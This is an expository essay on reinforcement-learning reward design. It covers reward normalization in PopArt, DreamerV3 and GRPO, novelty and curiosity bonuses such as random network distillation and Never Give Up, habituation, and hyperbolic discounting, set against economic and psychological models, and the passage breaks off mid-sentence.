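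DreamerV3, a program by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that trains in a learned model of its environment, divides its returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that distance is smaller. This matters when rewards are rare. If one return in a hundred is 1 and the rest are 0, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it would make the rare success about ten times as large. The percentile distance is 0, so DreamerV3 divides by 1 and the success stays at 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues had already described a percentile version of PopArt in their appendix, which is equivalent to using the mean and standard deviation when targets are normally distributed. Popular open-source libraries still offer reward clipping and division by a running standard deviation.

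### Utility thresholds that follow the rewards

PopArt and percentile scaling rescale linearly. Economists have a nonlinear counterpart, in which utility is steepest where outcomes are most common. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) models an agent whose utility function has a limited number of levels, separated by N thresholds. The agent chooses between two options drawn at random from the same distribution. If both options fall between the same two thresholds, it has to guess.

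To make as few mistakes as possible, the agent needs thresholds that divide the reward distribution into equally likely parts. The thresholds eventually reach these positions if, whenever a reward lands between two neighbouring thresholds, each moves a small step towards the other. A single threshold moves up after a reward above it and down after a reward below it, so it settles at the median. With many thresholds, the utility of a reward approaches the proportion of rewards that are smaller. If conditions improve permanently, the thresholds rise and average utility returns to its old level.

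Minimizing the number of mistakes treats small and large losses alike. Robson and colleagues cite Nick Netzer's result that thresholds should be less concentrated to maximize fitness. Where rewards are one-eighth as common, thresholds should be one-quarter as dense, rather than one-eighth. No simple rule achieves this exactly, but one that also accounts for the distance between thresholds comes close when there are many of them.

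This adaptive utility shares a purpose with PopArt, and both estimate the distribution of outcomes as they go along. But because the utility is a curve, it can reverse the ranking of gambles, as Rayo and Becker's step function does with the hunt and the bush. PopArt's straight line cannot. Robson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that chance has settled each option's value before the agent chooses.

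This kind of adaptation is well established in the senses. Neurons in the retina adjust to the surrounding light so that their firing rates cover the current range of intensities. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* describes intense research into whether neurons that respond to value adapt in the same way. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* applies the idea of adaptation to choices between rewards.

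### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO, the method that trains language models on several answers to the same prompt, rescales each prompt separately. After subtracting the group's mean reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction q of the answers is correct and correct answers earn 1, this standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). For a group of 8:

| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Average size, with division | Average size, without division |
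|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation introduces a *difficulty bias*, because very easy and very hard prompts have small standard deviations and so gain weight. Engineers have long standardized advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which scales every prompt's advantages by the same factor. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits both the division by the standard deviation and the division by answer length.

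*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, accepts the objection and describes GRPO as giving the most emphasis to prompts whose answers are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect. The table supports this for the one unusual answer in a group but not for the group as a whole. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of a group with one correct answer from 0.44 to 0.66 of an evenly divided group's weight, so its advantages are still smaller on average.

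The division can also change what the model maximizes, which subtracting a baseline does not. Let p be the model's true pass rate on a prompt. In a very large group, the average update is the slope of p divided by √(p(1 − p)), and this is the slope of

2 arcsin √p.

Training then maximizes the sum of this quantity over the prompts instead of the sum of the pass rates. An improvement from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The curve is symmetric, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 1% to 2%. An engineer who wants to emphasize hard problems therefore also emphasizes problems the model has nearly mastered, and to the same degree.

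With groups of 8 answers, the effect is much weaker. At a pass rate of 1%, the true standard deviation is about 0.1, but any group of 8 that produces an update has a standard deviation of at least 0.33. Averaged over all possible groups, a small gain in the pass rate counts about 1.4 times as much at 1% as at 50%, compared with 5 times as much in very large groups.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that earlier work had identified the arcsine as a *variance-stabilizing transform*, which is an argument for using it. The pass rate in a sample of G answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G), which depends on p. After the transformation, the standard error is about 1/√G for almost any p, so equal distances on the new scale are about equally easy to detect. This is close to the economists' concern with discrimination, but the arcsine is steepest where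 sampling noise is smallest, whereas the adaptive utility function is steepest where outcomes are most frequent.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues do not show how much harm dividing by the standard deviation does. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy, but it removed division by response length as well, and that change more likely explains the shorter answers. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation also fails to remove a bias that arises when training uses only groups with both correct and wrong answers. For example, when the true pass rate is 10%, such groups of 8 answers have an average pass rate of 17.6%, so their mean is too high a baseline.

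*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) isolates the effect of the division for a less common kind of reward that depends on the other answers in the group. When diverse answers earned a bonus, the division shifted the predicted final balance between two answers by up to 0.19 in probability, and trained models came within 0.01 of the prediction. On opinion questions, the division made no clear difference in groups of two and slightly worsened the result in groups of four.

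The same paper points out that in a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The better answer gets 1 and the worse −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100. This is a step function with its threshold at the group mean, which makes it the closest match in GRPO to Rayo and Becker's peer comparison. But the two are alike only in purpose, because GRPO applies the step to sampled rewards during learning, while the forager uses it to compare expected happiness.

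### Action gaps

In reinforcement learning, the *action gap* of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions. It is a close counterpart to the difference in expected happiness that the forager must be able to detect. At the forager's fork, the gap is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If each value estimate can be wrong by as much as e, the agent is certain to rank the two actions correctly only when the gap exceeds 2e, so 2e corresponds to ε.

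Many researchers have blamed small action gaps for the poor performance of agents with low discount factors. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested this explanation on a chain of 50 states where going left is always best. Their agent shared its estimates between neighbouring states, and with low discount factors it failed to find the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times as large, made no significant difference. Raising all the values by 100, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values, also made no significant difference.

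The result of multiplying the rewards follows from how this agent learns. Its estimates are weighted sums, so if they start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies every estimate and error by 100, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. Rayo and Becker's ε, by contrast, doesn't change when happiness becomes steeper, so a steeper function helps their forager. The experiment is good evidence that this agent has no fixed ε, but it cannot show whether scaling would help an agent that has one.

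The other result seems to conflict with reward centering, where removing a large offset helped. The results probably differ because van Seijen and colleagues updated every action in every state equally often, so errors in the offset were less likely to favour one action over another.

One proposal is that the problem lies in how much the gaps between action values differ from state to state. Suppose the states form a line with a single reward of 1 at the left end, and each action always moves the agent in the chosen direction. The difference in value between moving left and moving right, n steps from the end, is then γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99, the gap at 50 steps is 61% of the gap at one step, but with γ = 0.9 it is less than 0.6%. A value approximation that is accurate enough to identify the better action near the reward can therefore fail to do so further away.

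Van Seijen and colleagues address this by learning the logarithm of the value. Equal ratios become equal differences, so with γ = 0.9 the gap is about 0.21 at every distance. Because the logarithm is curved, averaging it over uncertain outcomes would undervalue gambles, so they average the outcomes on the ordinary scale before taking the logarithm. They prove that the method converges to the same values as Q-learning.

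The method solved the chain even with low discount factors. On Atari games, its best discount factor was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary DQN, but much lower ones such as 0.5 brought no improvement on the six games used for tuning. The researchers accept that their explanation needs further tests. If it is right, a learner needs a signal steep enough for the decision at hand in every situation, similar to what Rayo and Becker's moving threshold provides.

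### What people lose when situations mix

People also seem to rescale rewards separately in each situation, which can mislead them later. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about four pairs of symbols by trial and error. Two pairs offered gains, one of €1 and the other of 10 cents, and two involved losses of the same sizes. In each gain pair, the better symbol paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. A final test mixed symbols from different pairs and gave no feedback.

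The better symbol from the 10-cent pair is worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol from the €1 pair is worth 25 cents. Across all the mixed choices, people chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time it appeared and the 25-cent symbol 41% of the time. They also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two. Similarly, people tended to prefer the better symbol from a pair, even though it occasionally lost 10 cents, to the worse symbol from another pair, which occasionally won 10 cents.

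A model with partial rescaling fitted these choices best. It mixes the actual reward with a relative one, in which the better outcome of a pair counts as 1 and the worse as 0:

reward = ω × relative + (1 − ω) × actual

In relative terms, the 10-cent symbol is worth 0.75 and the €1 symbol 0.25. With absolute values measured in euros, the mixed value of the 10-cent symbol is 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), and that of the €1 symbol is 0.25 for any ω. Modest rescaling is enough to reverse the ranking, which happens once ω exceeds about 0.26.

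A later experiment by Bavard and colleagues offered 800 participants prizes of 10 points or 1 point. When participants were tested on a choice between a symbol worth 2.5 points on average and one worth 0.75, they chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time. Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed these data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* and proposed a different cause. In their model, people combine the points they earn with an internal reward, which is 1 for getting the best outcome available and 0 otherwise. The reversal then comes from the satisfaction of reaching a goal and doesn't require a limit on the range of the brain's signals.

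The accounts differ when there are three options. If the outcomes are 14, 50 and 86 points, rescaling by the range gives the middle one a value of 0.5, while the goal signal gives it 0. Molinaro and Collins report that their model explained seven data sets as well as range adaptation or better, including one from a new experiment that they planned in advance and replicated. But in the data from 800 people, their model accounted for only 34% of participants, compared with 19% for range adaptation and 20% for a model that combines learned values with learned action preferences. People may differ in how they value outcomes. The reversal alone is weak evidence that evolution shaped human rewards around limited discrimination.

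### Whether normalized agents make the same mistake

The PopArt and GRPO experiments did not include a test of this kind, but the algorithms' equations give some predictions. An agent that divides its rewards by a separate scale in each situation and then compares the results across situations will make the same mistake as people. Clipping leads to the same choice in the later experiment because it turns both 10 points and 1 point into 1. But the clipped agent would make this mistake even if it had seen the two symbols together from the start, whereas people learned the better symbol in each original pair more often than not.

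PopArt avoids the mistake if the agent converts values back to the original units before comparing them. But Hessel and colleagues' agent chooses actions with a policy rather than its values, and a policy can have the same weakness even without scaling. Suppose an agent stores one preference number for each symbol, starting at zero, and chooses between the two symbols shown using the same kind of formula as the forager at the fork. Each policy-gradient update raises one number in a pair by as much as it lowers the other, so the two always add up to zero. Once the agent has learned to favour the better symbol in each pair, every better symbol has a positive number and every worse symbol a negative one. In a mixed choice, the agent will therefore favour the 7.5-cent symbol over the 25-cent one, whatever baseline or scale it used.

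In a language model, a habit that affects many prompts is the equivalent of a symbol that moves between situations. Suppose brief answers earn 1 point more than long ones on half the prompts and 10 points less on the other half. With one brief and one long answer to each prompt, GRPO's division gives the brief answer +1 on the first half and −1 on the second. These values average to zero, even though brief answers earn 4.5 points less per prompt on average. The problem is smaller when every prompt has the same rewards of 0 and 1, as in most training on mathematics, because the gap between the two rewards is then the same on every prompt.

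## Novelty bonuses that fade

Rescaling rewards helps only an agent that finds some. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for an expert. According to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a program that acts at random picks up the first key about once in every few hundred thousand steps. Engineers therefore often add a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. (A high aspiration level also makes an agent explore, but it does so by making familiar states disappointing.)

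### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the present visit. The agent learns from

r + β/√N(s),

where r is the task reward and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root has a statistical motive. The standard error of an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least about the payoff.

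Suppose the forager values each action by its average result so far, and the orchard was bare on its first two visits. Without a bonus, it values the path at 0 and the bush at 2, so it never goes back to the orchard. With β = 10, a third visit to the orchard brings a bonus of 10/√3, which is worth 5.20 after discounting. The bush is worth more at first, but its bonus shrinks with every trip. A tenth trip to the bush would be worth 2 + 10/√10 = 5.16, so the forager tries the orchard again.

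Once the forager has learned that the path is worth about 4.5, the bonus can draw it back to the bush only while 10/√N exceeds 2.5, which is no longer true after the fifteenth visit. A constant bonus of 3 would keep the forager at the bush permanently, because the bush plus the bonus would be worth 5, more than the path's 4.5.

A novelty bonus is part of the reward, whereas UCB adds its bonus when it compares arms. Prediction errors therefore carry the novelty bonus back to earlier states, so the agent can learn to cross familiar ground to reach an unfamiliar place.

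### Screens that never repeat

Counting fails when almost every state is new, as with the screens of a video game. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, which it derives from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model simply counted screens, these would be

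ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1),

where N̂ is the count for this screen and n̂ is the total. Solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If training raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94. If it raises the probability only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. So a screen that resembles many earlier ones can count as familiar the first time it appears.

*Random network distillation*, the method of Burda and colleagues, needs no probabilities. It works as follows:

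1. A *target* network with random weights, which never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers.
2. A *predictor* network learns to reproduce that list, training only on screens that the agent has visited.
3. The squared difference between the two lists is the bonus.
4. As the predictor trains on more screens of the same kind, the difference shrinks and the bonus fades.

The target's numbers have no meaning, but the predictor is accurate only on the kinds of screens it has trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar a screen is. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of the digit.

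In the games, the program divides the bonus by a running standard deviation. It estimates the values of bonuses and game points separately, which lets it count future bonuses, but not future points, after a game ends. Because later bonuses still count, the agent is not deterred from a risky jump towards a room it has never seen. If later points counted too, the agent could collect an easy early reward, deliberately lose, and start again.

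The table gives average final scores on four games with rare rewards. The "next-screen" bonus is the error in predicting features of the next screen from the current screen and action.

| Game | PPO without a bonus | Next-screen bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
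| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Burda and colleagues believed their program was the first to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even agents trained on the bonus alone, without the score, consistently found more than half of the rooms. But the first level has four keys and six doors, and the last two doors, one behind the other, each need a key. To open both, the agent must pass up easier doors that would reward it immediately, and the bonus rarely made up for that loss. Agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get often kept taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

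### Novelty within an episode

A bonus that fades for good can fade too early. Once the agent knows a corridor well, nothing draws it back there, even if the corridor leads to rooms it has not explored. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, therefore combined two measures of novelty:

bonus = (1/√n) × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The count n is the approximate number of similar screens the agent has seen in the current episode, based on a memory that is cleared before each episode. The factor α measures novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. It is 1 when the error from random network distillation is average, and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that. An unusual screen with α = 3 gets three times the normal bonus. The factor never drops below 1, so the agent gets a bonus for even a familiar corridor again in every new episode.

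This bonus does not disappear with experience, so it could permanently distort the agent's choices. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes the same point about two other bonuses with a within-episode component, which lack the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged. To address this problem, Badia and colleagues trained a family of policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus. One has a weight of zero and pursues only the game score.

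The program's median score over 57 Atari games was 1,344%, on a scale where a human player scores 100%. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where random network distillation had scored −3. Its successor, *Agent57* (2020), also learns which policy in the family to follow and which discount factor to use. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games.

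### The noisy television

Novelty bonuses are meant to fade as experience makes things familiar, but pure noise never becomes familiar. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen will watch static on a television forever. A fair coin has the same effect. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the agent has seen.

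This *noisy-TV problem* explains the score of 400 in the table. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent standing at the edge of a room could not tell whether one more step would take it into the next room, and it ended up moving back and forth between the two. Random network distillation avoids this version of the problem because the target's output is fully determined by the current screen.

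It offers less protection when the screen itself contains noise, because each pattern of static is a new screen. Badia and colleagues illustrate this with a maze whose walls change colour at every step. Their program compares screens using features from a network trained to predict which action led from one screen to the next. The wall colours do not help with that prediction, so training does not push the network to represent them. These features might also leave out things that matter to the task but that the agent cannot control, such as the weather at the orchard.

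Another remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. The error on a coin toss stays at 0.25, so the agent soon earns no reward for watching one. Burda and colleagues thought such methods needed too much computation to use at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes a new method of this kind, still calls robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem.

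A subtler weakness of visit counts is that they reward variety even when there is nothing to learn from it. When β = 1, a hundred observations of one symbol earn a total bonus of about 18.6, while 25 observations of each of four symbols earn about 34.6. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but this turns off a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds of everything the display can show. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the paper's count-based bonus skips the inspection and keeps the display on. Every policy that maximizes a discounted reward for surprise does the same.

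Viteri and colleagues also prove that rewarding the total information gained, without discounting, always favours a strictly more informative policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. All these results concern policies that maximize the reward exactly, so a program that is still learning may behave differently.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

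From 2016 to 2020, this research centered on Atari agents, but much of the recent work is on language models. A model in training often settles early on one way of solving problems and then stops producing the different attempts it could learn from. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to fix this with novelty bonuses.

It is hard to decide when two long answers are the same. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) first turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and counted how many answers fell into each region of the space. Most fell into the same region or neighbouring ones, so the counts did little to identify novel answers. (*ExTra* (2026) also uses embeddings, but measures the distances between them.) *CDE* then switched to measuring how unlikely each answer was under the model, using the average of −log π over the tokens, where π is the probability that the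 model gave each token.

A bonus for surprise can also reward noise, as in the noisy television problem, because a string of random characters is very surprising. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so that it cannot make a wrong answer look good. They also reduce its weight during training, because the bonus does not depend on how often the model has tried an approach. This reduction mattered a great deal in their tests, where a constant weight gave the same average score on four mathematics benchmarks as no bonus.

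*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates visit counts with simulated coin tosses. Each time the model reaches a state, the program draws random values of +1 or −1 as labels. A second network learns to predict the labels, and its best prediction is their average. After N visits, the average of N such values has an expected square of 1/N, so the square of the network's output estimates 1/N. Similar states lead to similar outputs, so the method also works on text the model has never produced. The program also filters out repetition, needless code and rare characters that the model generates only because they earn the bonus.

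| Bonus | Training method | Average accuracy without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, weight reduced in steps (Dai and colleagues) | GRPO | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Surprise, constant weight (Dai and colleagues) | GRPO | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Coin-toss counts (Zhang and colleagues) | GRPO | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| Coin-toss counts (Zhang and colleagues) | DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 42.2% | 44.9% |

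The two groups used different models and benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The gains are small, and each group measured them in mathematics on a single model, one with 4 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion.

Repetition is easier to detect when a language model acts in a simulated world. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract a fortieth of the reward for success whenever the agent receives an observation it has already had in that episode. They trained two agents for 100 steps on household tasks described in text, one with this penalty and one without, keeping all other settings identical. In familiar scenes, 37.0% of observations were repeats for the agent trained with the penalty, compared with 59.3% for the other agent. The agent trained with the penalty found the object it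 needed in 87.5% of episodes, compared with 76.6% for the other.

After 300 steps, the agent with the penalty succeeded in 94.0% of the household tasks and 78.3% of tasks in a simulated web shop. The best earlier methods reached 90.6% and 67.1%, but Dupty and colleagues took those figures from other papers, so the controlled comparison is better evidence that the penalty itself helps. The penalty resets each episode, like the within-episode part of Never Give Up, and does not fade over the agent's lifetime. An agent can avoid it altogether by finishing the task without repeating itself.

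### Habituation and novelty decay

An experience can lose its appeal in two ways, which discussions of curiosity often confuse. A reward can lose its effect because the agent has come to expect it (*habituation*), or a novelty bonus can shrink because the state has become familiar, whether or not that state is rewarding (*novelty decay*).

The difference is visible in a state that always gives a reward of 10 and in a new state that gives no reward. Suppose one agent receives only the reward minus the reward it expected. Its expectation starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the actual reward after each visit. Another agent receives the full reward plus a novelty bonus with β = 1.

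| State | Visit | Habituating agent | Agent with a novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays 10 | 1st | 10 | 11 |
| | 4th | 7.29 | 10.5 |
| | 100th | 0.0003 | 10.1 |
| Always pays 0 | 1st | 0 | 1 |
| | 4th | 0 | 0.5 |
| | 100th | 0 | 0.1 |

Habituation removes almost all the appeal of the good state, while novelty decay removes only the bonus and leaves the 10 units that made the state worth visiting. In the empty state, the habituating agent has nothing to get used to, but the other agent still gets a novelty bonus for looking.

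The two also respond differently to loss. If the good state stops giving reward after the hundredth visit, the reward falls almost 10 below the habituating agent's expectation. The novelty bonus stays near 0.1 because the state is as familiar as before.

### Expected prediction error

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses habituation to produce something that looks like curiosity. His agent chooses its own goals, and each goal g comes with its own reward, which is 1 when the agent reaches g and 0 otherwise. An agent that simply chose the goal with the highest value would keep returning to the nearest one it could reach. Gershman proposes that the agent should choose by *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the prediction errors that it can expect while pursuing the goal:

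U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …], where δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t).

V̂ is the agent's estimate of value for that goal, and V is the true value under its present policy. The rewards in the sum add up to the return, which averages V(s₀). The estimates contribute

[γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + [γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)] + …

Each positive term cancels with the negative term in the next bracket, so the series telescopes and only −V̂(s₀) remains. Therefore

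U = V − V̂.

The derivation assumes that V̂ is bounded, so that discounting eliminates the last term, and that V̂ stays fixed while the agent adds up the errors. Gershman notes that generalized advantage estimation with λ = 1 estimates the same quantity.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that pursuit of a goal ends when the agent reaches it.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away, mastered | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
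| Five steps away, better than the agent thinks | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Out of reach, and the agent knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder than the agent thinks | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The agent chooses the goal five steps away. As V̂ rises from 0.20 to 0.59, U falls to zero and the goal loses its appeal, although the reward for reaching it is unchanged. A random display also loses its appeal once the agent has learned how often it produces the desired pattern. The sign of the error matters too, because an agent that sought out both positive and negative errors might spend much of its time getting less reward than it predicted.

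The subtraction does not change the best policy within a single goal, because it is potential-based shaping with V̂ as the potential. It matters only when the agent compares goals, since each goal has a different V̂. Gershman also describes a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, which keeps a fraction α of the value of a mastered goal. An agent with nothing left to learn would then pursue the most valuable goals.

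The proposal is theoretical, and Gershman writes that it is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm. The agent has to predict U before it chooses, but if it could predict its own surprises accurately, it could add the prediction to V̂, and no surprise would be left. The scheme therefore needs a second estimate that changes before V̂ does. U may also give the agent no reason to start practising for a goal it has no idea how to reach, because V and V̂ can both be near zero under its present policy.

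Gershman cites findings in psychology that are consistent with expected prediction error. In one experiment, when adults told 4- and 5-year-olds to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach. When the adults invited them to make a game of it, the children tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. But such experiments were not designed to test expected prediction error against other explanations, such as that children simply like jumping.

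### Curiosity without an evolutionary model

The biological evidence for novelty bonuses comes mainly from neuroscience. Dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles a reward prediction error, also respond to some new stimuli that have never come with a reward, and the response weakens as the stimuli become familiar. In 2002 Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed that these neurons signal bonuses as well as reward prediction errors, and they considered both novelty bonuses and potential-based bonuses. Their proposal is an interpretation of how the brain works, and it does not show that selection favoured such a bonus or that the bonus falls as 1/√N.

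The economic models do not fill this gap, because Rayo and Becker, and Robson and Samuelson, derive habituation for agents that already know the odds of every action and so have nothing to explore. Simulations come closer to a derivation. A reward for neglected actions helped Sorg and colleagues' short-sighted bird, and searches over reward functions have produced other forms of curiosity.

Novelty bonuses and natural curiosity can therefore be said, provisionally, to share a purpose. Both plausibly help a learner that would otherwise settle too early on what it knows, but no evolutionary model leads to the engineers' formula. Novelty bonuses only resemble the habituation in Rayo and Becker's model, since both fade with experience but address different limitations.

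Gershman's formula, V − V̂, is harder to classify because it has the same form as happiness in the quadratic-cost version of Rayo and Becker's model, where an outcome counts by how far it exceeds the expected one. But Rayo and Becker's forager compares all its actions against a single reference point, so it keeps choosing the best action even when its average surprise is zero. Gershman's agent subtracts a different amount for each goal and drops a goal once it has mastered it. Gershman also proposes his formula for its useful properties, whereas Rayo and Becker derive theirs from limits on the agent. Given these differences, this too is a resemblance rather than a shared equation.

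## Discount factors derived from hazard, and discount factors that are learned

The discount factor γ affects how long an agent will wait for a reward. Impatience has an obvious evolutionary explanation, because an animal may die before a delayed reward arrives. In some tasks, γ is exactly the probability that the agent survives each step. But engineers also lower γ because an agent that knows little about its surroundings often makes fewer mistakes if it doesn't look far ahead.

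### The discount factor as a chance of survival

Suppose the forager does not discount at all, but a predator kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. The orchard still yields 5 units on average, but the forager arrives only 90% of the time, so the path is worth 4.5, the same as with γ = 0.9 and no predator.

The same holds in general. An agent that survives each step with probability γ is alive to collect a reward t steps away with probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward is therefore

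r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

which is the discounted return. As Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, point out, the two values are equal for every policy. The expected number of steps, counting the present one, is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to an expected 100 steps.

This reading holds only if the danger is the same whatever the agent does. If the path is more dangerous than the bush, no single γ describes both. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that making the discount factor depend on the state and action might solve it.

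### When the hazard is unknown

The *hazard rate* h is the rate at which the chance of survival shrinks. If h is constant, an agent survives for a time t with probability e^(−ht), so the discount factor γ is e^(−h). A hazard rate of 0.01 gives a γ of about 0.99. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) covers the case where the agent does not know h.

Suppose the agent considers small hazards the most likely and larger ones progressively less so, following an exponential distribution with mean k. Its density is (1/k)e^(−h/k). The overall chance of surviving until t is the average of e^(−ht) over this distribution:

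∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is *hyperbolic* discounting. With a mean hazard of 0.01 in both cases, the discounts are:

| Delay | Hazard known to be 0.01 | Hazard unknown, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

The values in the two columns diverge because an agent that survives for a long time probably lives in a safe environment. If the agent has survived until step t, the expected hazard is k/(1 + kt), which falls from 0.01 at the start to 0.005 after 100 steps.

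Fedus and colleagues cite many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically. In their example, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. A hyperbolic discount of 1/(1 + kt), with k = 0.2 per day, produces this reversal. Tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth 1.1/1.2, or about $0.92 million, which is less than $1 million today. When both offers are delayed by a year, the larger one is worth more, since 1.1/74.2 is greater than 1/74.

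Uncertainty about the hazard explains why someone would give these two answers on the same day, but not why they would change their mind when day 365 arrives. By then the stranger's promise has held for a year and the expected hazard has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.003 per day, so waiting one more day for an extra $100,000 is still the better choice. Someone who plans to wait but then takes the smaller amount must either have failed to learn from that year or have some other reason to be impatient.

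### Many exponential discounters in one agent

Q-learning cannot simply replace γᵗ with 1/(1 + kt), because its prediction error relies on each step of delay shrinking later rewards by the same factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, that factor changes from step to step. With k = 1, the first step of delay cuts a reward by half and the next step cuts what remains by a third.

Fedus and colleagues get around this by returning to Sozou's integral. Substituting γ = e^(−h) turns the average over hazards into an average over discount factors:

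1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

An agent can therefore learn an ordinary value function for each of several discount factors γ₁, γ₂, … and add them up:

Q_hyperbolic ≈ Σ (γ_{i+1} − γ_i) w(γ_i) Q_{γ_i}

Their Atari agent learned ten value functions, with discount factors up to 0.99. The ten functions shared all but the final layer of one neural network, so the extra computation was small. A decade earlier, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) had shown in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* that a collection of "micro-agents", each with its own exponential discount factor, discounts hyperbolically as a whole.

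Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path i has i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The agent learned in a safe version with k = 0.05. In the test, each episode had its own hazard, drawn from the matching exponential distribution, and rewards were not discounted. The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, while estimates based on a single discount factor had errors between 0.566 and 2.809. The formulas show where a single factor goes wrong:

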